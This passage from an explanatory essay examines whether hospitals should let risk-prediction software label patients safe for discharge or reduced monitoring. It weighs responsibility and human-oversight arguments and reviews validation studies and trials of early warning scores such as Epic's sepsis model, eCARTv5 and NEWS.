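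But two patients with similar records may not be alike, and a consistent rule repeats its mistakes. The ITU guidance mentions a Californian medical institution that used a formula to allocate COVID-19 vaccine. Very few doses went to the workers most likely to catch the virus, while senior doctors at low risk got priority. If Joan's software underrates the danger of living alone, it will do so for every patient who lives alone. Two doctors would probably disagree about some of those patients, and a disagreement can alert the hospital to a problem. However, a hospital can correct one formula more easily than the habits of forty doctors, if somebody looks for the error.

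### Does a better prediction make a better decision?

The first premise of the accuracy argument is weaker than the second, because a monitoring decision depends on more than a prediction of what is likely to happen. It also depends on how bad each outcome would be and for whom.

Some simple algebra helps here. Let *p* be the chance that Joan deteriorates. Let *L* be the extra harm she suffers if that happens at home instead of on the ward, and let *c* be the harm of keeping her in for longer. That includes broken sleep, the risk of catching an infection, and the delay for whoever needs her bed. Sending her home does less harm on average when

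*p* × *L* < *c*, or equivalently *p* < *c*/*L*.

The software estimates *p*, but even a perfect estimate would not settle who should go home. The threshold, *c*/*L*, depends on a value judgement, as it did for Drug A. By choosing 2%, the hospital in effect decided that deteriorating at home is 50 times as bad as a longer stay. If Joan dreads being ill alone and doesn't much mind the ward, she might put the ratio at 200, which lowers her threshold to 0.5%, so she should stay. A man with the same score who hates hospitals might put it at 25, which raises his threshold to 4%, so he should go home.

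With eleven people waiting for beds, *c* is higher than yesterday, so there is a case for sending home patients who would have stayed on a quiet day. Doctors already do this, often without saying so. A hospital could program the software to raise the threshold when the emergency department fills up, but then the queue would be part of the reason for Joan's discharge, and someone should be willing to tell her that.

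The estimate *p* may also be too low if no doctor sees the patient before discharge. The software learned from past discharges, and a doctor saw each of those patients first. If doctors kept back patients who had good numbers but looked ill, the data include few such patients. Joan's 1.5% would then describe people who had both good numbers and a doctor's approval.

A defender of delegation can accept most of this and reply that doctors are not especially good at finding out what patients want either. The hospital could ask Joan about her preferences on a tablet and adjust her threshold accordingly. This reply is fair, because although a prediction alone doesn't determine the decision, and someone therefore has to ask Joan and defend the choice of threshold, neither job obviously requires a doctor to approve each discharge.

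### Who answers for a death at home

Suppose that Joan goes home and dies on the second night. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with machines that learn, there may be nobody to blame for an outcome like this. He called the problem the responsibility gap:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and enough knowledge of what it might do.
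2. When a machine learns its own rules from data, neither its makers nor its users can fully predict or control what it does.
3. Therefore some harms occur for which nobody deserves blame.

Habli and colleagues trace the two conditions in the first premise back to Aristotle and apply them to doctors. Their example is the AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses 48 items from the patient's record to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for each four-hour period. The doctor makes the final choice, but has handed over the interpretation of the data, can't change how the system does it, and often can't find out how it reached its answer. The developers and safety engineers are in a similar position, because they can't specify everything that might matter at the bedside. Habli and colleagues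 conclude that none of these people robustly meets the traditional conditions for blame.

For a discharge label, the gap is narrower than this suggests. Nobody could have predicted that Joan in particular would die, but the committee that chose the threshold knew that some patients would. If the hospital has seen that 8 of every 1,000 patients sent home come to serious harm, it can hardly plead ignorance when one of them does. It also controlled the threshold, the purchase of the software, and the rule that no doctor had to check. A committee that accepted the risk after careful testing may not deserve blame, any more than a surgeon whose patient dies of a known complication, but it can still be asked to justify its decision.

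The WHO group went further in the ITU guidance, saying that institutions have a duty to take responsibility for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even when nobody can explain the results in detail. It also suggested a "faultless" model, which holds everyone who developed or deployed the technology responsible, regardless of their intent or how little control they had. This model would help Joan's family get compensation and give the developer a reason to fix the software. But her daughter would not learn from it whether anybody had done wrong, which may be what she most wants to know.

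The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite outcome, in which people blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early criticism fell on the operators. A light on their panel showed only whether the system had signaled a valve to close, so it went out even though the valve was still open.

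On Joan's ward, the crumple zone would probably be the nurse who clicked "confirm" on the discharge screen, one of thirty such clicks that day. The nurse did not choose the software, could not see how it had reached 1.5%, and had no authority to keep a bed occupied. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for its error.

It would also be wrong to excuse everyone at the bedside. The night nurse heard Joan say that she felt "not right" and could have written it down. The WHO group warned that doctors who bear all the blame become scapegoats, but also that doctors who bear none may approve whatever the machine recommends without checking it. Blame should depend on what each person could have done with the time, information and authority they had. The night nurse therefore deserves a little blame, the nurse who clicked almost none, and the committee a good deal. Legal liability may be divided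 quite differently.

### What nobody wrote down

Another argument against delegation is that the patient record is incomplete. A good decision about Joan depends on facts that nobody has entered. The software has only the record, but a person at the bedside can find out the missing facts, so a person should decide.

Habli and colleagues use sepsis to show how a clinician's judgement can differ from a system's. Patients lose fluid through their breath and skin, which nobody can record electronically, so a system might recommend more fluid for a patient who any clinician can see already has too much. A clinician might also disregard a very abnormal blood result because someone probably mishandled the sample. Patients also tend to believe that the clinician treating them acts out of goodwill, which plays no part in how a program produces its output.

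The argument's weak point is its assumption that the person will be at the bedside. A doctor who clears a discharge list from a desk has the same record as the software and reads it less patiently. The hospital could also fill some of the gaps by having staff record who will be at home with each patient and whether the patient feels ready to leave. That would have caught both of the missing facts about Joan, but it would not catch something nobody thought to ask about, such as a boiler that broke down last week. The argument therefore gives the hospital a reason to have someone talk to Joan before she leaves, but hardly any reason to have someone sign a form about her.

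### Would a doctor's signature help?

One compromise is for the software to propose the discharge and a doctor to approve it. Habli and colleagues think this puts the doctor in a dilemma. She can spend ten minutes with Joan and form her own opinion, in which case the software has saved little time, or she can accept the label blindly, which leaves her with even less control and understanding.

The hospital could also delegate only some of the decisions. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) discusses software that classifies bone marrow cells and suggests that a model should pass a case to an expert when it is unsure. He also criticises turning a probability into a definite answer. Joan's label does this, making her 1.5% look the same as another patient's 0.1%. The hospital could have a doctor see everyone who scores between, say, 1% and 3% and let the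 software handle the rest. A doctor would then have seen Joan. This would not help patients whom the software confidently and wrongly scores at 0.1%, who may be the ones with the most missing from their records.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two influential conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase they took from the debate about autonomous weapons. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts around it and to the reasons that matter to the people who design and deploy it. The second, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

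Neither condition requires a signature on each case. Joan's hospital could satisfy the second by putting a senior doctor in charge of the software who knows how it fails and accepts responsibility for it. The plan would still fail the first condition, because the daughter's phone call makes no difference to the label. A doctor who accepts every label satisfies neither condition. One difficulty is that both conditions can be met to different degrees. Any hospital can name a responsible person, but the theory does not specify how much that person has to understand.

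Ben Green, who studies public-sector algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to catch the algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. Agencies nevertheless treat the review as a safeguard and adopt tools they should have rejected, and when something goes wrong, both agency and vendor can blame the human. Green also told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*).

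At Joan's hospital, for example, the committee might reject the plan to discharge patients by label alone as too dangerous, then agree to add a doctor's approval. If the doctors then approve nearly every discharge, Joan is in almost as much danger as under the rejected plan.

Green proposes moving oversight from the individual to the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that any human review works, and get public approval before it starts. His evidence comes from government, and doctors may do better than officials because they have clinical training and can examine the patient. A poor check can also be better than none if it catches one patient in ten and the hospital does not relax its other standards, but Green doubts that these conditions hold. He is surely right that a hospital that relies on a reviewer to make software safe should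 first test whether the reviewer does so.

Gitau also worries that if software takes over the routine cases, doctors will get less practice at them and may gradually lose the skill they need to spot its mistakes. A review that works in the first year might therefore not work in the tenth. He recommends deliberately maintaining that skill and designing the screen so that doctors can easily disagree with the software.

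### What the professional bodies want

The main professional and health bodies, however, say that a human should decide. The first principle of the WHO's June 2021 guidance was to protect human autonomy, because people must remain in control of medical decisions, according to UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021). The ITU text has "full control".

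Yet the same text says that using AI for specific, well-defined decisions may be entirely justified. The two passages are consistent only if "full control" includes control over which decisions to delegate, which the WHO group listed among the ways to keep oversight meaningful. The group also wanted clinicians to be able to override the machine, and the machine's autonomy to be "intrinsically reversible", but Joan's discharge is hard to reverse once she is asleep in her flat.

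The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, is stricter. Its 2025 statement replaced one from 2019 and introduced the term "physician-in-the-loop".

The *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) requires a licensed physician to review every AI output before it affects a patient's care. Applied literally, this rule would require 24,000 reviews a day at a hospital with 1,000 patients and a model that produces a new output for each patient every hour. The preamble is less strict and accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, under human accountability. The association also wants physicians always to hold final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment, but asks for liability to be shared. Elish would probably see that final responsibility as a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame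 for the failures of an automated system they had little control over.

In May 2026 the World Health Professions Alliance, which represents nurses, pharmacists and other professions as well as doctors, called for "licensed health professionals" to keep final clinical authority (WHPA, 2026). This wording would let a nurse overrule Joan's label, which makes more sense on a ward, where nurses do most of the monitoring. A month later the American Medical Association adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026), although its billing codes have a category for autonomous software.

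These bodies mostly state their position without arguing for it, and they represent people whose authority is at stake. They could still be right, because someone has to be able to stop a bad discharge before the patient leaves, and at present that person is a clinician.

### Is Joan owed a human decision?

One view is that Joan has a claim to a human decision however good the software is. The computer scientist Reuben Binns has explored the idea that justice to an individual means judging each case on its own merits, without generalising from other people's, and that only human judgement can do this. A risk score is built by generalising from other patients. Doctors generalise from past patients too, but they can also notice that Joan is an exception, explain the decision to her, and change it when she objects.

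The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in 2020 that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often serve people better than a right to a human one. If the doctors' choices lead to 14 bad outcomes per 1,000 and the software's to 8, Joan might sensibly prefer the software. She would then need a way to challenge it when it is wrong about her. The WHO group asked for such "contestation rights" for people affected by decisions about who gets scarce care.

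Appeals work badly for discharges, however. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit can appeal and get the money back, but if Joan's pneumonia returns at three in the morning, her only recourse is to call an ambulance. She therefore needs a simple way to appeal before she leaves. If she says she would rather stay, the discharge should stop until a clinician has seen her.

Even that would favour patients who speak up. The ITU guidance notes that some patients may feel unable to refuse because they assume the computer knows best, and that hospitals are unlikely to tell patients when AI was involved. If Joan doesn't know that software made a decision, she can't challenge it. A patient who is confused, or who speaks little English, is even less likely to object, so the hospital would need to send someone to those patients without waiting to be asked.

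The World Medical Association wants patients to be able to refuse AI and ask for a human-only assessment "where feasible", and to dispute its recommendations. Where AI is too deeply built into the system for patients to refuse it, the association asks that their data stay anonymous and untraceable. That might protect patients' privacy, but it doesn't replace a doctor's assessment, and a hospital could hardly monitor a patient using data it couldn't trace to them.

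Patients also have a stronger claim to a human decision when the hospital proposes to watch them less, because mistakes are then harder to catch. The hospital owes Joan an honest account of how it reached its decision, a conversation about whether she feels ready to go home and who will be there, and a clinician with the authority to keep her in if her answers are worrying. It may not owe her a doctor's independent prediction of her risk, which could well be worse than the software's.

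## Tests on past patient records

Joan's hospital would need to know how often its software is wrong before it could settle any of these arguments. The cheapest way to measure this is to run the software on the records of past patients. Such a test puts nobody at risk and can cover millions of patients. It is less reliable for predicting what happens when a hospital watches patients less closely, because staff were watching the patients in the records.

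### How the test works

Researchers feed stored data to the model in the order it arrived, so each score uses only what was available at the time. They then compare the score with what happened next, such as a death or a move to intensive care within 24 hours. The best tests use hospitals that weren't involved in building the model, because a model can learn patterns specific to one hospital's patients and charting.

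The usual summary of the result is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A low-risk label requires well-calibrated risk estimates as well as a good ranking. Good calibration means that of the patients given a 2% risk, about 2 in 100 have the event. If a programmer halved every estimate, the AUROC would stay the same, but a patient with a 3% risk would now show 1.5% and fall below the 2% threshold at Joan's hospital. Published tests of early warning scores seldom check calibration. This omission matters a great deal when a hospital uses a fixed threshold to send patients home, though it matters little when nurses use a score to decide whom to see first.

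Old records can also show how many alerts a threshold would produce and how many hours of warning they would give, but not whether acting on the alerts helps anyone. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026) note in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* that many studies have tested how well NEWS and its successor NEWS2 predict, but few have tested whether using them improves outcomes. A mediocre score may still benefit patients if it brings help sooner. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports fewer deaths among high-risk patients after its hospitals linked one such score to their rapid response teams.

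### Epic's sepsis model and the comparison of six scores

The best-known test of this kind was of a sepsis model from Epic, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model, and Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63 in an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

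Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the threshold the hospital used, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About one alert in eight was correct. Sepsis occurred in 5.4% of stays with no alert, compared with 6.6% of all stays, so the absence of an alert would have given a nurse very little reason to be less watchful.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers replied, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes. A billing code records that a patient had sepsis during the stay but not when it began, so it is a poor way to test an early warning. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling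 the model. The company advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients, changed its definition of sepsis, and made the model depend less on antibiotic orders. The 2021 figures therefore describe the model before the overhaul, but they are still a good reason not to rely on a vendor's own test.

Epic also sells a general deterioration score, the Epic Deterioration Index. Edelson, Krumholz and Rhodes (2024) compared it with five other scores on 362,926 ward stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. A machine-learned score called eCARTv5 had the highest AUROC, at 0.895. Edelson helped develop eCARTv5, so this result needs confirmation from people with no stake in it. More surprisingly, NEWS, which nurses can add up by hand, outperformed Epic's widely installed AI product, with an AUROC of 0.829 against 0.808. Edelson's connection to eCARTv5 has no obvious bearing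 on that comparison.

Rankings can change from one hospital to the next, so a hospital has to test a score on its own wards to know how it performs there. At Vanderbilt University's hospital in Tennessee, Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, chose Epic's index as their benchmark because it is the standard tool at many hospitals. They also cite earlier work in which it performed best among the available scores. On their records, which end in June 2021, its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.79, depending on how far ahead it had to predict. At a threshold of 60, it caught only 15% to 18% of the deteriorations.

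### What newer scores add

*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes the test that supported the FDA's clearance of eCARTv5 for detecting deterioration on wards. The model uses 97 items, including vital signs, blood tests, nurses' charting and recent trends. The researchers built it on 901,491 admissions in Illinois and tested it on nearly 1.8 million admissions at 21 hospitals in four other states. Its AUROC was 0.834, compared with 0.766 for NEWS. They then computed scores in real time for another 205,946 admissions and got an AUROC of 0.828. This is reassuring because live data can be late or incomplete in ways that archived records do not show.

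The difference is easier to judge in alerts:

| Score and threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Wrong alerts for each correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5, moderate (93) | 51.8% | 9.0% | 10 |
| NEWS, moderate (5) | 49.7% | 5.4% | 18 |
| eCARTv5, high (97) | 38.6% | 14.2% | 6 |
| NEWS, high (7) | 28.0% | 9.9% | 9 |

At about the same sensitivity, the newer score would cut wrong alerts by more than 40%, a reduction that a rapid response team would notice. For a low-risk label, the sensitivity column is the main concern. Churpek and colleagues counted individual scores, and the median patient had 46. A sensitivity of 51.8% means that nearly half the scores computed in the day before a death or a transfer to intensive care were below the moderate threshold. Staff who reduced a patient's monitoring whenever the score was below 93 would have had many chances to do so in the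 last hours before an emergency.

A large Danish study found that a machine-learned model had little practical advantage over NEWS. The preprint *Complex models, marginal benefits* compares how well the two predict death within 24 hours, using data from 2.16 million admissions to fifteen hospitals from 2018 to 2023. The model ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.932 against 0.902, but the researchers calculated that it would add at most 1.8 correct identifications per 10,000 patients.

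That figure is a difference in net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alarms from the number of correct alerts:

net benefit = (correct alerts / *n*) − (false alarms / *n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the risk at which staff would want an alert. If *t* is 5%, *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out one correct alert. An extra 1.8 per 10,000 could mean 1.8 more dying patients found, or the same number found with 34 fewer false alarms.

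The average combines very different results for different patients. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026), which summarises the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports a gain of 78.1 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 7 or more and only 0.9 among those with 4 or less. Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for patients who are already unstable.

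That may be sensible, but the 0.9 is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. Few patients with low scores die within a day, so even a perfect model could add only a handful of correct identifications per 10,000. The study also counted only deaths, while a hospital deciding which patients to watch less closely would care about emergency transfers too. Still, anyone who sells software to identify safe patients should have to show that it does this better than NEWS, and these results suggest the margin will be small.

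### Why asthma looked safe

A model that would kill people can also get an excellent result in a test on old records. The standard example comes from 1990s research on pneumonia. Gregory Cooper and colleagues (1997) used the records of about 14,000 patients to compare how well several kinds of machine learning predicted which patients would die. They wanted to help doctors treat low-risk patients at home, much like the plan for Joan.

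One of the methods produced readable rules, including one that said pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma raises the risk. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a model that shows the effect of each factor separately. They found the same pattern for asthma and similar ones for chest pain and heart disease.

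Invented numbers show how the error arises. A hospital treats 1,000 patients with pneumonia, and its staff send everyone with asthma to intensive care.

| | Patients | Where staff treated them | Deaths in the records | Deaths if all had gone to an ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 200 | Intensive care | 6 (3%) | 30 (15%) |
| No asthma | 800 | Ordinary ward | 64 (8%) | 64 (8%) |

A model trained on these records predicts a 3% risk of death for patients with asthma. If the hospital watches everyone below 5% less closely, it moves all 200 of these patients out of intensive care, and 30 die instead of 6. A test on the next year's records, collected before the change, would still show that the model is almost perfectly calibrated, because it predicts 3% and 3% die. The table's final column can be filled in only because the numbers are invented. A real hospital has no records of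 patients with asthma who went without intensive care, and it would not get any by adding a million more patients treated in the same way.

Usually some patients get the extra care and others don't. Let *w* be the share of similar patients whom staff watched closely, *r*₁ the risk with close watching and *r*₀ the risk without it. The rate in the records is then

*w* × *r*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *r*₀.

If staff sent 90% of the asthma patients to intensive care, the overall rate in the records would be 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 15% = 4.2%, still below the threshold. Someone who wants to reduce monitoring needs to know *r*₀. The 10% who went without intensive care would not give a reliable estimate of it, because staff probably chose the patients who looked healthiest.

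Researchers can correct for some of this. The Danish team used propensity weighting, which uses each patient's record to estimate their chance of getting an intervention, then gives more weight to patients who didn't get it but resembled those who did. The method fails if staff acted on something they never wrote down, such as a patient's grey face. It also fails for the 200 patients in the table, because all of them got the intervention.

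Readable models can help because a doctor who sees a rule that asthma is protective will probably object. To avoid this kind of error, Cooper's group preferred a simple model for use with patients, although a neural network had predicted more accurately. But a doctor can only object to a rule that looks wrong. If the model learned that patients with a particular blood result were safe, when they were safe because doctors always watched them closely, the rule might look reasonable.

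The same problem can affect much simpler proposals. *National Early Warning Score for Predicting Clinical Outcome of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* concerns patients with blood clots in the lungs, some of whom hospitals watch closely in high-care units. The researchers suggest that doctors could consider not using high care for patients with a low score. In their data, 47 such patients would have avoided high care, and one of them died suddenly after more than 48 hours of stable low scores. The researchers report a negative predictive value of 98%, but with so few patients the true death rate could be as high as 10%. These patients also seem to have been in high care at the time, so their records are weak evidence of what would have happened to them elsewhere.

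### Scores that follow the doctor's orders

A model can also do well on past records by picking up what doctors already suspect. A doctor who thinks a patient has sepsis orders blood cultures, which look for bacteria in the blood, and often starts antibiotics. If the model uses those orders, or the extra results that follow, it gives the patient a higher risk score because the doctor is worried. The score then looks accurate, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

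Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested Epic's sepsis model on past patient records. When they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A warning would be most useful before any tests or treatment for sepsis, but with data from that period the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024).

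For a model that adds attention, this mostly means wasted alerts. It is more dangerous when a model labels patients low-risk, because the absence of orders then counts as reassurance. The Wigan model, which had far fewer false alarms than NEWS2, treats rarely ordered blood tests this way. When a patient lacked one, Joshi and colleagues filled in a normal value, assuming doctors had seen no need for it. For a blood marker of heart strain, 92% of the values were filled in this way. The assumption is usually right, and the model performed about as well without that marker. But filling in normal values makes a patient nobody thought to test look the same as one whose result was normal. If doctors start ordering fewer tests for patients labelled low-risk, the missing tests will be counted as normal results and help to confirm the label.

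Test scoring can also be lenient. Joshi and colleagues counted a correct alert 12 to 24 hours before the event as a success, but didn't count a low score in those hours as a miss. They reasoned that even the healthiest ward patients have their vital signs taken every 12 hours, so a later check could still catch the problem. That is fair for a model that only raises alerts, but a hospital that used low scores to space out the checks would delay the later checks this scoring relies on.

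### Predictions that make themselves true

Once staff act on a model's predictions, those predictions change the outcomes. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) describe a model that predicts how long cancer patients will live after radiotherapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so doctors might use the prediction to spare them the treatment. But fast-growing tumours can respond better to radiotherapy. These patients would then miss the treatment that would have helped them most and die early, as predicted, so the model would still appear accurate in a later test.

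Suppose a score gives each of 100 frail patients on a ward a 50% chance of dying, and staff respond by no longer calling the intensive care team for them. If 70 die instead of 50, the score will separate the frail patients from healthier ones even more clearly, and its AUROC will probably rise.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that good calibration after deployment does not prove that a model helps patients. If a model was well calibrated on the old records and stays well calibrated once doctors are using it, patients with a given score are having the event as often as before, so the model has not changed their outcomes. When an alert is useful, its prediction should look wrong afterwards, because staff arrived in time and the patient recovered. Retraining the model on the new records then risks repeating the asthma error, because the patients saved by the alerts look as though they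 were never in danger.

The measured accuracy of a low-risk label depends heavily on which events the hospital counts. If patients labeled low-risk die because nobody was watching, their deaths are recorded and count against the label. Milder events, like the slow heartbeats at the ten Midwestern hospitals, may go unrecorded, which makes the label look more accurate. Even a transfer to intensive care, which most of these studies count as deterioration, happens only after somebody notices that the patient is ill.

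### Patients with fewer measurements

An overall figure can hide poor performance in one group of patients. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, 25 in each of two equal groups, and nurses measure the first group every 4 hours and the second every 12. If the software catches 20 of the 25 in the first group and 10 of the 25 in the second, its overall sensitivity is 60%, but three-quarters of the misses are among the patients nurses measure least often.

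When eCARTv5 and the Wigan model have no new reading, they carry the last one forward, which can make gaps in the readings hard to see. If a patient's vital signs were normal at 8 a.m. and nobody has measured them since, the calculation still uses those values at 7 p.m. Under the NEWS2 schedule, patients with the lowest scores are checked least often, so a low-risk label tends to be based on the oldest data.

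Missing breathing rates may have weakened eCARTv5 in one of its tests. The model's most important input is the patient's highest breathing rate over the past day, and staff seem to have charted breathing less often in the largest of the three health systems tested. The model had its lowest AUROC there, 0.807, slightly below the 0.812 of an older, simpler version of eCART. Churpek and colleagues nevertheless write that the new version consistently outperformed the old one. Missing breathing rates can't fully explain the lower score, because they were even more common in later data from the same system, where the new version was ahead again.

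Churpek and colleagues tested many patient groups separately, and the AUROC was at least 0.81 in all of them. It was highest for obstetric patients and lowest for patients with heart failure and for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. This spread is narrower than many people would have feared. But the AUROC does not give the share of cases missed at a particular threshold, and a hospital would need that figure for each group before using the score to reduce the group's monitoring.

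Older patients are a particular concern because they make up much of a hospital's work. NEWS does not include age, so an 85-year-old man gets the same score as a 25-year-old man with identical vital signs, although the older man is much more likely to die. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older*, a study of 50,645 patients, found that five scores were only fair at identifying patients at risk.

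Measurements can also be less accurate for some groups. Michael Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared fingertip oxygen readings with blood samples taken at almost the same time. Among patients whose fingertip reading was 92% to 96%, the true oxygen level was below 88% in about 12% of Black patients and 4% of white patients. A score that uses the fingertip reading will underestimate the risk for those patients, and so will a test on records that contain no blood samples.

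### What nurses notice

Joan told the night nurse that she felt "not right", and the nurse didn't write it down. Some evidence suggests that this kind of information would improve a score. Researchers in the Netherlands developed a list of nine signs that worry nurses, including a patient saying they feel unwell. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* cites several studies in which this list helped identify patients at risk of critical illness.

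At Vanderbilt, Arvelo and colleagues looked for signs of worry in the pager messages that staff send each other. They left out messages from the three hours before an emergency, because those might simply have reported it. The messages alone predicted deterioration less well than Epic's index. A model combining the two caught 25% of deteriorations in the next 12 hours, compared with 17% for the index alone, and about 10% of its alerts were correct, compared with 4% for the index. The AUROC rose only from 0.773 to 0.797, and the comparison somewhat favoured adding the messages, because the combined model made predictions only when a new message arrived. More than half of the emergencies had no message in the six hours before them.

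Nurses also reveal concern by checking a patient more often. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues studied 63,285 intensive care admissions in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026), using data from 36 to 12 hours before the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or left. Nurses had recorded blood pressure about 35 times for patients who went on to die or have a cardiac arrest and 22 times for the others. An older early warning score was correct in 12% of its alerts, compared with 26% for a model that combined the score's components with the frequency of charting. The model also identified slightly more of the patients who died or had a cardiac arrest.

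Some of that improvement may come from fitting the model to the data, since the older score used fixed points. It is also unclear how much of the extra charting reflects a nurse's own worry. Intensive care nurses may take more readings because a doctor ordered them or because a drug requires them, in which case the model's predictions again depend on the doctor's orders. The results might not carry over to wards, where nurses have many more patients and less freedom to spend extra time with one.

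Even so, this evidence counts against using a score to remove nurses' visits. If a low-risk label cuts a patient's checks from six a day to two, the software gets four fewer sets of readings and the patient has four fewer chances to tell someone that something is wrong. How often nurses chart also stops reflecting how worried they are, because they are following the software's schedule. A model that did well on records full of nurses' observations could do noticeably worse once its scores led nurses to make fewer of them.

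Researchers can check part of this in advance by deleting readings from old records and running the model again. The Danish team did something similar by removing blood pressure and temperature from NEWS. Yesil reports that this lost 0.1 correct identifications per 10,000 among patients with low scores and 60.2 per 10,000 among those with high scores. The team estimates in the preprint that the shorter check would save about three minutes each time, or the equivalent of 98 full-time staff a year. It looks worthwhile for low-risk patients, but the nurses in the records had taken every measurement and could act on a fever or low blood pressure, so the results may not hold if nurses stop checking for them. The researchers therefore call for a trial that randomly assigns groups of patients to the full score or the short one.

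## Trials and rollouts of software that calls for more attention

A hospital has to send alerts to someone to find out whether the alerts help patients. Many hospitals have done this with software that calls for more attention to patients, because a false alarm usually takes up only some staff time.

### Accurate alerts that changed nothing

Two early randomised trials took place at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (Bailey and colleagues, 2013) tested software that alerted a nurse when a ward patient's risk crossed a threshold. The software identified patients at higher risk, since 10.4% of those it flagged died, compared with 1.2% of the others. But flagged patients died or moved to intensive care just as often whether or not a nurse received the alert.

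A ward nurse who gets an alert has other patients and may still have to persuade a doctor to come. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, Kollef and colleagues (2014) sent alerts directly to the rapid response team instead. They enrolled 571 patients on eight medical wards and withheld the alerts for the control group. In the alert group, 17.8% of patients moved to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of the controls. Deaths did not differ either, but patients in the alert group had shorter hospital stays.

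That trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Suppose a fifth of high-risk patients die without alerts, and alerts would prevent about one in six of those deaths. A trial would need roughly 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, eight times as many as Kollef and colleagues had.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes a study in which Armando Bedoya and colleagues automated NEWS and found no change in deaths or intensive care admissions. Clinicians complained of too many alerts, and bedside nurses largely ignored the score.

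### A remote nurse between the software and the ward

Escobar works at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals that tried to solve this problem by keeping the score away from ward staff. Its Advance Alert Monitor estimates the chance that a ward patient will die or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. An alert reaches the patient like this:

1. The software recalculates the risk every hour and raises an alert when the chance of deterioration in the next 12 hours reaches 8%. This produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.
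2. A specially trained nurse, working remotely, reviews the patient's chart and contacts the rapid response nurse at the hospital.
3. The rapid response nurse, who has no regular patients of her own, assesses the patient and contacts the patient's physician.
4. The physician decides what to do, which may mean a move to intensive care, an urgent talk with palliative care specialists, or both.
5. The remote nurse keeps following the case and checks that the hospital has carried out the agreed steps.

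Two nurses and a physician therefore review the case before the patient's treatment changes. They have time to do so because the software predicts 12 hours ahead.

Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals, one or a few at a time, between August 2016 and early 2019. This let Escobar's team compare flagged patients at hospitals already using it (15,487 hospital stays) with patients who would have set off an alert at hospitals still waiting for it or in the year before the rollout (28,462 stays). Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of the flagged patients and 20.4% of the comparison patients had died. After adjustment for age, illness and general trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval, 10% to 22%).

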